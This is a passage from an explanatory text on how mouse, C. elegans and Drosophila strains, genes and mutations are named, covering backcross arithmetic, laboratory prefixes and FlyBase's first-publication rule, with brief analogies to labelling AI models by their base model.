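If a mutation arises within an inbred strain, or researchers make it there, and the mice are never crossed to another strain, the name has no donor to list. It has only a hyphen between the strain and the mutation, as in C57BL/6JEi-*tth*, where *tth* is a mutation that causes a tremor and a tilted head. Geneticists call such a strain coisogenic, meaning that it should differ from its parent strain at only one gene. It allows the cleanest comparison between mutant and normal mice, although the committee warns that there may be further mutations elsewhere. An AI specimen fine-tuned directly from a known base model has an equally simple ancestry, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model.

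### The backcross arithmetic

To make a congenic strain, breeders cross a donor mouse with a host mouse and then backcross the carriers of the chosen gene to the host strain. The first hybrids count as generation 1, and half of their DNA comes from the donor. Each later mating halves the expected donor share again, except near the chosen gene:

donor share at generation *N* = (1/2)<sup>*N*</sup>

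The textbook's formula, (1/2)<sup>*N*−1</sup>, gives the proportion of genes at which the mouse has a donor copy. The other copy of each of those genes comes from the host, so the donor's share of the DNA is half that, or (1/2)<sup>*N*</sup>. The tenth generation, N10, results from one cross and nine backcrosses.

| Generation | Genes with a donor copy | Donor share of DNA not linked to the chosen gene | Expected donor segment around the chosen gene |
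|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 6.25% | 3.1% | 39 centimorgans |
| N7 | 1.6% | 0.78% | 28 centimorgans |
| N10 | 0.20% | 0.098% | 20 centimorgans |
| N14 | 0.012% | 0.006% | 14 centimorgans |

The committee allows a full stop in the name from N5, when it puts the donor's contribution at less than 3.2%, in line with the formula. It considers the strain fully congenic at N10, when it expects the unlinked donor share to be "less than 0.01". If 0.01 is a fraction, as it was for inbred strains, this means 1%. The expected share is already below 1% at N7 and is about 0.1% at N10.

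A few lines later, in a passage on "speed congenics", the threshold has a percent sign. To make these strains, breeders test DNA markers across the genome and breed only from the offspring with the least donor DNA, which can achieve the equivalent of ten generations in as few as five. The strains count as congenic if the unlinked donor share is less than 0.01%, which ordinary backcrossing would not be expected to reach until N14. A speed congenic with 0.05% donor DNA would therefore fail, even though ten ordinary generations leave about twice as much on average. The percent sign is probably a mistake. The 2010 and 2013 versions of the guidelines have "0.01" in both places.

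### Why nearby DNA persists

When a mouse makes eggs or sperm, the chromosomes in each pair exchange pieces at random points. An exchange can easily separate the chosen gene from donor DNA at the far end of its chromosome, but it separates the gene from donor DNA right beside it only if it happens in the short stretch between them. Breeders keep only the offspring that inherit the gene, so they usually keep the donor DNA beside it too.

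The expected length of the remaining donor segment is 200(1 − 2<sup>−*N*</sup>)/*N* centimorgans, or roughly 200/*N* after the first few generations. Two points one centimorgan apart are separated in about 1% of eggs or sperm. Going from ten generations to twenty would only halve the segment but would cut the unlinked share about a thousandfold.

Any difference between B6.129P2-*B2m<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*/Dcr and ordinary C57BL/6J mice could therefore come from a 129P2 gene near *B2m*. The textbook considers this much harder to rule out by breeding than an effect of stray donor DNA elsewhere in the genome. Breeders can separate a stray gene from the mutation by crossing the strain to its host again, then see whether the trait goes with the stray gene. To remove nearby DNA, they have to look for offspring with a crossover close to *B2m*, first on one side and then on the other. By testing enough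 mice, they can cut the segment to five centimorgans or less in about eleven generations.

Sometimes researchers study the donor segment itself, and the strain name then gives the segment's approximate limits. B6.CBA-(D4Mit25-D4Mit80)/Lt has a segment of chromosome 4 from strain CBA/J, marked by the DNA markers D4Mit25 and D4Mit80. These are only the outermost markers tested, so the segment may extend past them.

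### Marking an uncertain background

Many mice have a messier history than one host and one donor. The committee has symbols for several degrees of mixing and uncertainty.

| Form | Example | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphen only | C57BL/6JEi-*tth* | One strain, in which the mutation arose |
| Full stop | B6.129P2-*B2m<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*/Dcr | One host and one donor, at N5 or later |
| Parentheses | C3.129P2(B6)-*B2m<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*/Dcr | Host and donor, with possible traces of a third strain |
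| Cg | B6.Cg-*Ank1<sup>nb</sup>*/Brk | A host, with donor DNA of mixed or unknown origin |
| Semicolon | B6;129P2-*Ackr4<sup>tm1Dgen</sup>*/Mmnc | A mixture of two strains |
| STOCK | STOCK *ey4*/BOC | More than two strains, or a source that is unknown or not inbred |

Full stops and semicolons in strain names are easy to confuse, and Linder calls the difference "subtle but critical". The host strain is a reasonable control for mice whose strain name has a full stop, but there may be no good control strain for mice whose name has a semicolon, because they could have a large share of DNA from either parent strain.

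The *B2m* mutation has been in both kinds of strain. B6;129P2-*B2m<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*/Unc is a mixture. Breeders crossed the mutation from it into another strain, C3H/HeJ, to produce C3.129P2(B6)-*B2m<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*/Dcr, where "(B6)" means that some C57BL/6J DNA may have been transferred with the mutation.

Strains with different histories can have the same name. B6(D2)-*mut*/Lab, a made-up name in the guidelines, fits a mutation that arose in C57BL/6J and was crossed into DBA/2 and then back. It also fits a mutation that arose in a hybrid of the two strains and was then crossed back to C57BL/6J. The name indicates that the mice may carry DNA from both strains, but not which crosses produced them.

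Cg is vaguer still, because a reader cannot tell from it whether the origin is unknown or merely complicated. In B6.Cg-*Ank1<sup>nb</sup>*/Brk, the mutation came from mice that were not inbred. In B6.Cg-*Kit<sup>W-44J</sup> Gpi1<sup>a</sup>*/J, the two alleles came from recorded sources, C3H/HeJ and CAST/Ei, and the name has Cg only because there are two sources.

The label STOCK omits the genetic background, even when much of the history is known. The *ey4* mutation, which leaves mice without eyes, appeared in a congenic strain that carried a targeted mutation. Bo Chang's laboratory removed the targeted mutation by crossing the mice once or twice to C57BL/6J, then bred siblings together for many years. The name includes none of this history. Some STOCK lines are inbred, so the label does not mean that the mice differ from one another. The committee strongly recommends giving a line a proper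 strain name once it is inbred, but does not require one.

Even so, a symbol for a mixed or unknown background is better than no symbol. If the label on an AI specimen leaves out the base model, a reader cannot tell whether the specimen's maker did not know the base model or thought it too obvious to mention.

Readers of older names also need to know which rules applied at the time. The 2010 guidelines allowed a semicolon between two strains only. The 2013 version allowed up to three strains, as in B6Brd;B6Dnk;B6N-*Tyr<sup>c-Brd</sup> Jph3<sup>tm1a(KOMP)Wtsi</sup>*/Mbp, whose three parts are all sublines of C57BL/6. The 2024 version again allows only two. It describes the three-part form as a one-time exception for certain strains from large knockout projects, although it was a general rule in 2013, and explains the form only so that people can read existing names, not create new ones. The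 committee began accepting the full stop from N5 in the late 1990s, so in an older paper it probably means ten generations.

### What the name leaves out

The 2024 rules leave the number of generations out of a strain's name and put it in the accompanying information or in parentheses after the name, presumably because the name would otherwise have to change with each generation. The 1995 textbook included the number in the complete name, as in B6.BALB-*c* (N15F8), for a strain with fifteen generations of crossing to the host and eight of brother-sister mating. Without the count, a strain at N5 and a strain at N20 have names of the same form, although the expected unlinked donor share is more than 30,000 times larger in the first.

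The name does not give an individual mouse's genotype either. C57BL/6J-*Aqp2<sup>cph</sup>* carries a kidney mutation, and mice with two copies of it usually die young. Breeders maintain the strain by mating mice that have one copy, so its mice may have two copies, one or none. Some strains vary at a coat colour gene that their names omit. In 129P3/J, for instance, some mice have the albino allele and others have the chinchilla allele.

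Strain names also don't record drift that nobody has noticed. A colony keeps its name through any number of mutations until somebody finds one, although a new colony gets a new code even if its mice have not changed. The committee asks suppliers to state how many generations separate their mice from the parent strain, which at least lets buyers estimate the risk of drift.

### Checking names against DNA

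Geneticists can now check a strain name against the mouse's DNA. MiniMUGA, a test that reads DNA markers across the mouse genome, can estimate how much of a sample comes from each known strain, as Blanchard and colleagues (2024) describe in *The updated mouse universal genotyping array bioinformatic pipeline improves genetic QC*. Sometimes the markers allow a more exact name. In UNC School of Medicine's *MiniMUGA Sample Report* (2022), one strain's data sheet lists its background as 129S/SvEv, and the test narrows this to the substrain 129S6/SvEvTac.

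In a survey published in *Science* in May 2026, Fernando Pardo-Manuel de Villena and colleagues tested 611 samples from 341 strains in a US network of mouse repositories. Beckwith reports in a news release about the survey, *Improved genetic quality control required to ensure mouse models’ rigor*, that half the samples differed in some way from their official names, and that only about 20% of the strains fully met the expectations their names created. The engineered mutation was generally present. The usual problems were a wrong substrain, the wrong type of strain, or inserted DNA that the name did not mention. According to UNC Health's *UNC launches new tool to ensure accuracy, rigor of mouse-based biomedical research* (2026), the extra DNA included genes for fluorescent proteins and for Cre, a DNA-cutting enzyme, either of which could affect an experiment. The part of the name that describes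 the allele was therefore much more reliable than the part that describes descent.

Many of the discrepancies were minor, and some strains were more uniform than their names implied. Francisco Javier Cubero and Yulia Nevzorova, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, point out that the survey covered repositories in one country and did not show that wrong names had led to wrong results. The problem probably extends beyond the United States. In INFRAFRONTIER's *Response to Growing Discussion on Genetic Quality Control* (2026), the European mouse archive acknowledges that strains from individual laboratories can arrive with incompletely documented breeding histories. Names based on those histories may therefore be inaccurate.

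The committee's 2024 guidelines allow people naming a strain to consider marker data, particularly if the data conflict with the breeding history or if the history is complicated or missing. They may use a full stop in the name if the measured donor share is low enough. This is optional, so a laboratory can still name a strain from its breeding records alone. A full stop used to show that someone had carried out a certain number of crosses, but now it can show instead that the donor share is as low as those crosses would be expected to leave it. For a researcher choosing a control strain, the measured background is more useful than the number of crosses.

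### The cost of long names

Names that record this much become hard to use. NOD.Cg-*Prkdc<sup>scid</sup> H2-K1<sup>tm1Bpe</sup> H2-Ab1<sup>em1Mvw</sup> H2-D1<sup>tm1Bpe</sup> Il2rg<sup>tm1Wjl</sup>*/Sz, which lists five alleles in order of their positions on the chromosomes, is impractical to say aloud. Linder, who supports the system, concedes that strain names are often "long and awkward" and still leave out information that researchers need.

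The committee compromises by letting a paper abbreviate a name after giving it in full once. Linder wants the full form in orders, breeding records and cage labels too. Writing out the full name seems worth the trouble because it identifies the host, the donor and the breeder, but this helps only if the full name appears. When it doesn't, readers have only the laboratory's own abbreviation. *Practical considerations for choosing a mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*, a 2017 review, notes that laboratories abbreviate the same names differently, and recommends giving the repository's stock number as well.

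Official abbreviations can lose information too. In the Mouse Genome Informatics list, B6 means either C57BL/6J or a C57BL/6 mouse of unidentified substrain. The longer forms B6J and B6N exist, but the curators use B6J in congenic names only when they need to distinguish between C57BL/6 substrains. A reader therefore usually cannot tell from a congenic name beginning with B6 whether the breeder used C57BL/6J or did not know the substrain.

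## The C. elegans scheme and its laboratory prefixes

Mouse strain names are long because mouse geneticists work with many strains and use the name to record which ones went into a line. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* came into genetics later and has a simpler history. Sydney Brenner described its genetics in 1974, and almost all the mutants geneticists had by 1979 came from one strain, N2. A worm strain's name is just a few letters and a number, such as CB1833, so anyone who wants its pedigree has to look it up.

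*A uniform genetic nomenclature for the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Horvitz, Brenner, Hodgkin and Herman, 1979) set out the naming rules. Representatives of all 23 laboratories then studying the worm's genetics had agreed to them after meetings at Woods Hole in 1977 and Cold Spring Harbor in 1979. The rules extended the names Brenner had used in 1974, and published names that did not fit had to change. *Caenorhabditis nomenclature* (Tuli, Daul and Schedl, 2018) traces the conventions for genes and mutations to bacteria and yeast, and those for rearranged chromosomes to fruit flies.

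### Genes, mutations and strains

The 1979 rules have a different form for each kind of name, so a reader can tell them apart at a glance.

| Kind of name | Form in 1979 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Three lower-case letters, a hyphen and a number | *unc-54* |
| Mutation | One or two lower-case letters and a number | *e190* |
| Strain | Two or three capital letters and a number | CB1833 |

The letters in a gene's name stand for a class of genes, and the number distinguishes the members of the class. Mutations in either *unc-15* or *unc-54*, for example, make worms uncoordinated. The mutation *e190* is in *unc-54*, so geneticists write it as *unc-54(e190)*.

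A class takes its name from the trait that geneticists first noticed or can most easily score. Horvitz and colleagues wanted these names to be general enough to suit undiscovered alleles. They named the *lev* genes after the drug levamisole, because one allele might make a worm resistant to it and another hypersensitive. They also ruled out capital letters for dominant alleles, whereas the mouse committee uses a capital initial for a gene known only from a dominant mutant. Today a class name can have four letters and can refer to the gene's product instead of a trait. The *mlc* genes, for instance, encode myosin light chains, parts of a muscle protein.

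Writers capitalize the abbreviation and drop the italics when they are describing a worm instead of a gene. An "Unc" worm moves badly, whichever gene is responsible.

Each laboratory numbers all its mutations in a single series, regardless of gene. The name *e190* is therefore unique by itself, while the mouse superscript *tm1Unc* is unique only with a gene symbol. A worm geneticist can name a mutation before anyone knows which gene it affects, and under the 1979 rules, authors should use the mutation's name alone until the gene is identified.

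### Reading CB1833

WormBase, the main database of worm genetics, publishes the current rules in its *UserGuide:Revised Nomenclature*. One example in the guide is the strain CB1833, whose genotype is *dpy-5(e61) unc-13(e51)*.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CB | The strain comes from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where Brenner constructed it |
| 1833 | Its number in that laboratory's series of strains |
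| *dpy-5* | Gene 5 in the class "dumpy", whose mutants are short and stout |
| *e61* | Mutation 61 in the Cambridge series |
| *unc-13* | Gene 13 in the class "uncoordinated" |
| *e51* | Mutation 51 in the Cambridge series |

Only a space separates the two genes, which means they are on the same chromosome, with *dpy-5* to the left of *unc-13* on the genetic map. A semicolon would mean they were on different chromosomes. There is no slash, so both copies of the chromosome have both mutations.

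MT688, a strain from Robert Horvitz's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the genotype *unc-32(e189) +/+ lin-12(n137) III; him-5(e1467) V*. The slash separates the two copies of chromosome III, and each plus sign stands for a normal gene. One copy has the *unc-32* mutation and a normal *lin-12* gene, while the other has a normal *unc-32* gene and the *lin-12* mutation. Both copies of chromosome V have the *him-5* mutation.

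### Two prefixes for each laboratory

Every laboratory in the scheme has one prefix for its strains and another for its mutations. Horvitz's laboratory uses MT and *n*, and Cambridge used CB and *e*. For MT688, the prefixes show that Horvitz's laboratory built the strain, but that only one of its three mutations, *n137*, came from there and the other two came from Cambridge. A full mouse strain name also identifies the allele's maker and the strain's breeder separately, but it uses one kind of code for both.

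The 1979 rules require the two prefixes to differ, without explaining why. The difference probably keeps readers from confusing a mutation with a strain if a printer or computer loses the capitals. But the two prefixes usually look nothing alike, so readers have to look up which ones belong together. WormBase's *December 2015 20 new labs have joined the community* (2015) lists pairs such as BTJ and *nct* for a laboratory in Taiwan, and JRS and *sun* for one in Washington State. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, the stock centre for worm strains, publishes three versions of the list of laboratory prefixes, sorted by laboratory head, strain prefix and mutation prefix.

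WormBase gives prefixes only to laboratories doing "dedicated long-term genetic research" on the worm. According to Tuli and colleagues, the prefixes belong to the head of the laboratory, who has to keep track of the names and the worms. When the head moves, the prefixes move too. Robert Waterston took *st* from St. Louis to Seattle, and *e* went from the Cambridge laboratory to Jonathan Hodgkin's in Oxford. A mutation with the prefix *e* may therefore come from either city, which makes the prefix a better guide to who is responsible for the records than to where the mutation was found.

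Once a laboratory has its prefixes, it can name new mutations and strains without asking anyone. Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues (2025) report in *From nematode to Nobel* that members of Horvitz's laboratory have made tens of thousands of strains, and that the stock centre has taken 917 of them as especially useful to others. If a central office had numbered every strain, most of its work would have gone to strains that no other laboratory ordered.

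### Plain type and confusing letters

The worm rules avoid superscripts, subscripts and Greek letters so that names are easy to write at the bench, on a typewriter and in print. A mutation therefore goes in parentheses after the gene, as in *unc-54(e190)*, rather than in a superscript, as in mouse names.

Tuli and colleagues point out that the naming scheme later made it possible for computers to search papers for worm genes with little ambiguity, partly because the names are not ordinary words and a hyphen separates the letters from the number. A search for the fly gene *white*, by contrast, would also find every mention of a white-eyed fly or a white background.

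Horvitz and colleagues also barred mutation prefixes ending in *i*, *l* or *o*, because these letters resemble digits and a number comes straight after the prefix. WormBase has not always enforced this rule. In December 2015 it announced the prefix *sal* for a laboratory in Salamanca, whose first mutation would be *sal1*. In many typefaces, this looks much like *sa11*, the eleventh mutation of a laboratory with the prefix *sa*.

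Authors may add letters after a mutation's number to describe it. The *ts* in *e1324ts* means the mutation is temperature-sensitive, and *sd* would mean it is semidominant, so that one copy has a partial effect. These suffixes are a convenience and don't define the mutation, so *e1324ts* and *e1324* are the same mutation. An author can omit or correct a suffix without creating a second name. The rules discourage three-letter suffixes because readers might mistake them for gene names.

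Some common abbreviations can become ambiguous. *Keeping neurons in shape with fats*, a 2026 teaching guide, explains that authors may write *ept-1(0)* instead of *ept-1(tm3093)* for a mutation that completely disables the gene *ept-1*. If another such mutation is found, the short form will fit both. Readers who want to obtain the worms need the full name, so the paper has to give it somewhere.

### Who numbers the genes

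Laboratories cannot number genes as freely as mutations, because two laboratories might give different genes the same name. The 1979 solution was to put one laboratory in charge of each gene class. Cambridge was responsible for about two thirds of the 31 classes that existed then, including *unc* and *dpy*. Someone elsewhere who found a new gene for uncoordinated movement would ask Cambridge for the next *unc* number. They could instead start a new class and register it with a central clearing house, but Horvitz and colleagues preferred existing classes when practical.

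Before asking for a number, a geneticist had to show that the gene was new. The usual method is to find the mutation's position on the chromosome and then cross the mutant with similar-looking mutants whose mutations are in nearby genes. If the offspring are normal, the two mutations are probably in different genes, because each parent has supplied a working copy of the gene that is faulty in the other. If the offspring are mutant, both mutations are probably in the same gene. This test assumes that both mutations are recessive, and Horvitz and colleagues warn that alleles of one gene do not always behave as expected.

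Central registration prevented duplicate names but not overlapping meanings. In the 1979 list, *che* and *tax* both stand for abnormal chemotaxis (movement in response to chemicals).

WormBase's guide now gives the number of gene classes as about 2,500. *WormBase 2024* (Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues, 2024) reports 10,838 names of this kind among the worm's 19,984 protein-coding genes, with an average of 180 new ones a year over the previous decade. Curators approve new classes and consult the responsible laboratory before adding a gene to an existing one. Curators also ask researchers to contact them before submitting a paper. The most common problem is that a proposed name already belongs to an unrelated gene in the worm or another laboratory species.

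### Two names for one gene

Even careful geneticists sometimes discover that two named genes are the same. If both names are in one class, the 1979 rules keep the lower number. Mutations once assigned to *unc-60* and *unc-66* all became alleles of *unc-60*. If the classes differ, the preferred name is the one that

1. has had more alleles assigned to it;
2. belongs to the more common class;
3. suggests the trait that is easier to score; or
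4. appeared in print first.

Geneticists should generally apply these tests in this order, so the date of publication matters only if the other three don't settle the question. Putting the number of alleles first reduces the number of records to correct. If five mutations are recorded under one gene name and one under the other, keeping the name with five means correcting one entry instead of five. But the discoverer of a gene may lose the right to name it to a laboratory that later found more mutations.

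### Why strains get new names and mutations do not

A mutation keeps its name even if its gene is renamed. Horvitz and colleagues state the rule as "Mutations are never renamed." The strain list in *Allele-specific suppression in Caenorhabditis elegans reveals details of EMS mutagenesis*, a study of mutations that cancel the effects of others, has an example. The older strain CB2210 has a mutation written as *sup-2(e997)*, where *sup* stands for "suppressor". In CB7550 the same mutation is written as *erd-2.1(e997)*, under a gene name that refers to a family of proteins. A reader who searches for *e997* can find both entries.

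The gene name in such a genotype gives the mutation's location, which later work may refine or correct. The mutation's own name can stay the same because it doesn't include the location. Mouse geneticists also kept the old symbol *c* when they identified the albino gene, but the allele's full symbol changed to *Tyr<sup>c</sup>*.

The rule is even stricter for rearranged chromosomes, because their names describe the rearrangement. *Df* stands for a deficiency, or missing piece, and *Dp* for a duplication. The published name stays even if further work shows that another category would be more appropriate. Horvitz and colleagues accepted that some names would be misleading in order to keep names stable.

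They took the opposite approach to strains. Someone who builds a strain with the same known mutations as an existing strain must give it a new name. The 1979 paper does not explain why, but *C. elegans Genetic Nomenclature Basics*, a guide from the Loer lab in San Diego, does. Geneticists often produce mutants by exposing worms to a chemical that damages DNA, and the worm they pick out may have other mutations besides the intended one. They can remove many of these extra mutations by outcrossing the mutant to normal worms, which works the same way as backcrossing in flies and mice. CB1490 is an outcrossed strain with the mutation *e1490*. The worm it descends from would appear to have the same genotype, but it also had the unwanted mutations. The guide therefore calls the strain number the safest label for a dish of worms.

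A mutation is a single change that can stay the same when it passes from one strain to another. Two strains with the same known mutations can still differ, because a strain is a whole genome, most of which may be unexamined.

WormBase applies the same reasoning to mutations that a laboratory re-creates in the test tube. It considers a new name desirable even if the change matches an existing mutation, much as the mouse committee does when different laboratories make identical edits. In both schemes, an allele's name refers to one event and its descendants, not to every piece of DNA with the same sequence. A retrained AI specimen resembles a rebuilt strain, because its makers have reproduced the intended behaviour but not the original weights.

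Worm geneticists can also stop a strain from changing by freezing it. Ambros and colleagues report that worms frozen in liquid nitrogen more than 40 years ago are still viable. This may be why the worm rules have no codes like those that mouse substrains accumulate as they pass between breeders. But a strain's name cannot show how long a laboratory has kept it growing since it was thawed.

### A list of differences from one strain

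Horvitz and colleagues wrote that a major purpose of their system was to let geneticists state the known differences between any strain and N2. WormBase defines the normal, or wild-type, version of every gene as the one in N2, and ties this definition to frozen stocks. A genotype therefore lists named differences from N2 without mentioning N2 itself. There are several kinds of difference, and each name starts with the mutation prefix of the laboratory responsible.

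| Difference from N2 | Letters after the prefix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A simple mutation | none | *e2123* |
| Added DNA that stays outside the chromosomes | Ex | *stEx5* |
| Added DNA inserted into a chromosome | Is | *mdIs18* |
| A piece of mobile DNA in a new position | Ti | *eTi13* |
| A missing piece of chromosome | Df | *uaDf5* |
| A duplicated piece of chromosome | Dp | *nDp17* |
| A region bred in from another natural strain | IR | *qqIR1* |

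Because every genetic difference has a unique name, "*e2123; mdIs18*" is a complete genotype. But it is nearly meaningless to a newcomer, so authors can expand it to *pha-1(e2123ts) III; mdIs18[pha-1(+) unc-17::GFP]*. The longer version shows that the mutation is in the gene *pha-1* on chromosome III and is temperature-sensitive. The part in square brackets shows that the added DNA includes a working copy of *pha-1*, and *unc-17* joined to the gene for a green fluorescent protein. These additions are optional and leave the short names unchanged, so the worm rules avoid much of the conflict between identifying and describing.

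A transgene's short name is unique only if it includes the laboratory prefix. In *juEx1[ept-1(+)]*, for example, *ju* is the prefix of Andrew Chisholm's laboratory. The 2026 teaching guide notes that some authors drop the prefix and write *Ex1[ept-1(+)]*, but any laboratory can have an *Ex1*.

Worm geneticists can list only a strain's differences because they share a reference strain. Mouse geneticists don't share one, so a name like B6.129P2-*B2m<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*/Dcr has to begin with the host strain. The worm rules come closest to this when researchers breed a stretch of DNA from one natural strain into another. In *qqIR1(X, CB4856>N2)*, part of the X chromosome comes from a Hawaiian strain, CB4856, and the rest of the genome comes from N2. AI specimens are more like mice in this respect, because their makers start from many base models and a list of changes would mean little without the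 base model's name.

A worm genotype lists only the known differences, so it omits background mutations that nobody has noticed. Authors can also use the term "wild type" loosely. *tRNA-derived RNA processing in sperm transmits non-genetically inherited phenotypes to offspring*, a 2026 study, labels worms as wild type when they are N2 with the mutation *fog-2(q71)*, which prevents hermaphrodites from making sperm. The methods section explains this, and the explicit genotype identifies the worms exactly, but someone who looked only at the labels in the results would assume they were ordinary N2.

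### Names for edited genes

Researchers can edit the same worm gene more than once with CRISPR and similar tools. Under WormBase's rules, each further edit gets a new mutation number. In the guide's example, a laboratory attaches the gene for green fluorescent protein to a gene called *bus-50*, along with a marker gene that helps identify the worms in which the edit has worked. This allele is *bus-50(e5002)*. The laboratory then uses Cre, a DNA-cutting enzyme, to remove the marker, which sits between two loxP sites. The fluorescent gene and one loxP site remain, and the allele becomes *bus-50(e5003)*.

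A mouse allele made this way would get a decimal, as in *Tfam<sup>tm1.1Lrsn</sup>*. The names *e5002* and *e5003* wouldn't show that one allele came from the other, since neighbouring numbers in a laboratory's series may belong to unrelated mutations. Optional square brackets can list what each allele contains, but that doesn't always reveal its descent. In the 2026 sperm study, for example, the brackets show that the alleles *pen3* and *pen4* of the gene *rnst-2* have the same fluorescent tag, and that *pen4* also has two changed letters of DNA that disable the protein's catalytic activity. The researchers could have made *pen4* by editing *pen3* again or by starting afresh, and the names don't show which.

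WormBase provides a way to record descent for DNA inserted outside genes. Its example is the insertion *eIs2002*, which contains the gene for green fluorescent protein. If a laboratory with the prefix *oz* replaces this gene with the one for mCherry, a red fluorescent protein, it names the result from its own numbered series, for example *ozIs909*. The full form is *ozIs909[unc-119::mCherry \*eIs2002]*, where the asterisk marks the parent. A search for *\*eIs2002* can then find all the derivatives whose makers recorded the parent.

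The mouse decimal is harder to omit because it is part of the symbol itself, while authors can leave out the asterisk with everything else in the brackets. But the asterisk notation gives the parent's full name, including the prefix of the laboratory that made the parent, and keeps the derivative's own name short however many rounds of editing came before.

### From 23 laboratories to more than 1,600

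The 1979 paper names one of its authors, Robert Herman of the University of Minnesota, as the person in charge of the clearing house. Herman cannot have done the job for long, because Tuli and colleagues credit Don Riddle and Mark Edgley with looking after names from 1979 until 1992. Riddle directed the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, which opened at the University of Missouri in 1979.

Hodgkin, another author of the 1979 paper, took over in June 1992. According to *Gene Names at WormBase* (Alliance of Genome Resources, 2007), he worked under a subcontract from the stock centre until May 2007, when the task passed to WormBase, and he continued there. Tuli and colleagues call him the "nomenclature czar" of a period in which geneticists finished sequencing the worm's genome and had thousands of newly discovered genes to name. In August 2013, WormBase announced that Tim Schedl of Washington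 University in St. Louis would be the new "coordinator and arbiter" (WormBase, 2013).

The worm community has relied on one or two curators at a time, whereas the mouse committee has members who vote. A single arbiter can decide quickly and consistently, but someone must be willing to take over when that person leaves. The arrangement has lasted through each change of curator so far, and Sternberg and colleagues expect gene naming to continue much as before while WormBase winds down and its data move to the Alliance of Genome Resources, a joint database for several species. Curators have also delegated some of the work. WormBase's *Ralph Sommer to be in charge of Pristionchus pacificus gene names* directs requests for that related worm to Ralf Sommer, a biologist in Tübingen.

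The number of laboratories has grown about seventyfold. WormBase's guide still gives an old figure of more than 500, and NIH RePORTER's *WormBase*, a grant summary, gives about 1,500. In the best recent count, Ambros and colleagues report that more than 4,100 laboratories obtained strains from the stock centre in the past ten years and that more than 1,600 of these have official prefixes. The full register is probably somewhat larger, since this count omits laboratories that ordered nothing in that time.

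Such growth would have exhausted the original supply of mutation prefixes. Those prefixes had one or two letters and could not end in *i*, *l* or *o*, which left 23 + (26 × 23) = 621 possibilities. The rules now allow a third letter, which adds another 26 × 26 × 23 = 15,548. Newer laboratories have longer prefixes, but older ones kept theirs, so no mutations had to be renamed.

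## FlyBase conventions and the authority of the first publication

Unlike worm geneticists, fly geneticists can publish a new gene name without first asking a curator to approve it. FlyBase, the main database of fly genetics, normally takes a gene's official name from the first peer-reviewed research paper that names it. Authors have used this freedom to choose memorable names, but the names of related genes often have nothing in common.

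### How the first paper decides

A fly gene can end up with several names if laboratories study it independently, or if geneticists discover that two named genes are the same. FlyBase's *Nomenclature* guidelines give priority to the name published first in a peer-reviewed paper reporting original research. FlyBase keeps the other names as synonyms.

An earlier version of the rule, in FlyBase's *Genetic nomenclature for Drosophila melanogaster*, also counted conference abstracts and entries in public DNA sequence databases. FlyBase doesn't explain why it stopped counting them. One possible reason is that a laboratory could have claimed a gene's name by depositing its sequence, without studying what the gene does.

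FlyBase will adopt a later name instead of the first if the research community clearly favours it, either for a single gene or for a whole family. The guidelines set no threshold for "clearly", so curators have to judge. The worm rules of 1979 had the opposite priority and used the date of publication only as a last resort. The fly rule is better for discoverers and easier to apply, since curators usually only have to compare dates.

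FlyBase (2009) gives four grounds on which its curators will rename a gene themselves:

- the name conflicts with the current rules;
- it is easily confused with another gene's name;
- the community clearly favours an alternative;
- a whole family of genes needs consistent names.

By March 2026, FlyBase's list of these changes covered 4,164 genes. The fly has about 14,000 protein-coding genes, so the curators have intervened often, although some changes may be as small as a capital letter.

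### First publication or prior approval

FlyBase's *Author Guidelines* tell anyone naming a new gene to follow the rules, contact FlyBase for advice before publication, or both. But a published name can still become established if the researchers did neither. By contrast, WormBase's *UserGuide:Nomenclature nematode* tells worm researchers to apply for a new gene name, and mouse researchers also submit theirs to curators.

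The main advantage of the fly system is that authors don't need anyone's permission. They also don't have to reveal unpublished work to an office, though the other systems have addressed this concern. Mouse researchers can reserve a name privately, and VGNC, the committee that names genes in several vertebrates, promises confidentiality on request in its *Recommended Nomenclature Instructions to Authors*.

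Freedom also produces memorable names. *Nomen est Omen*, an editorial on gene names, cites *Cheapdate*, which affects how quickly flies get drunk, and *Indy*, which affects how long they live. *Indy* stands for "I'm not dead yet", a joke from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*. Someone who doesn't know the joke could not guess from the name what the gene does.

Prior approval makes it easier to give related genes related names. Attrill, Falls and colleagues (2015), in *FlyBase*, note that researchers can often find a family of worm or human genes by searching for symbols with the same first letters. This generally fails for fly genes, because the first researchers to publish on each gene chose its name separately, often after a mutant trait. FlyBase therefore began publishing lists of related genes, which curators compile from the literature. By September 2015 these lists covered 2,143 genes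 in 278 groups. Each list includes the genes' common synonyms, so readers can find a family even when its official names don't match.

Curators can also rename a whole gene family. In *The UDP-Glycosyltransferase Family in Drosophila melanogaster*, Ahn and Marygold (2021) renamed 35 genes whose enzymes attach sugars to small molecules, which helps flies dispose of toxins. The discoverers of the first of these genes had called it *Dorothy*, after the character in *The Wizard of Oz*. It is now *Ugt36A1*, where 36 is the family, A the subfamily and 1 the gene. Under an international committee's rules, proteins in the same family are more than 45% identical, and those in the same subfamily more than 60%. A reader can tell from the new name that *Ugt36E1* is a fairly close relative.

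Marygold, Alic and colleagues (2020), in *In silico identification of Drosophila melanogaster genes encoding RNA polymerase subunits*, found similarly inconsistent naming among 31 genes for parts of the enzymes that copy DNA into RNA. Seven were named after the protein's weight, fourteen after the matching yeast or human gene, and one, *Sin*, after an unrelated interaction. The other nine had only a placeholder or no name. Marygold and colleagues proposed using the human names throughout because the fly proteins resemble the human ones more than the yeast ones, and the human names follow a single format.

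Prior approval would not necessarily have prevented this. Marygold and colleagues blame the "haphazard" names on the lack of a complete survey of the genes, and an approval office could not have placed each gene in a family that nobody had yet surveyed. Yeast and human geneticists also used different systems, so the office would have had to choose between them. Approval can, however, reliably stop two laboratories from publishing the same name for different genes. Under the fly system, curators have to find such clashes afterwards by reading papers. That work is harder to pay for now that FlyBase's Cambridge curators have lost their US funding (FlyBase, 2026).

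A committee can also follow the first-publication rule. When a chicken gene has several names and no exact human counterpart, *The chicken gene nomenclature committee report* gives precedence to the first published name, unless another has gained common acceptance. So how a field chooses between published names is separate from whether anyone checks a name before publication.

### Rules for gene symbols

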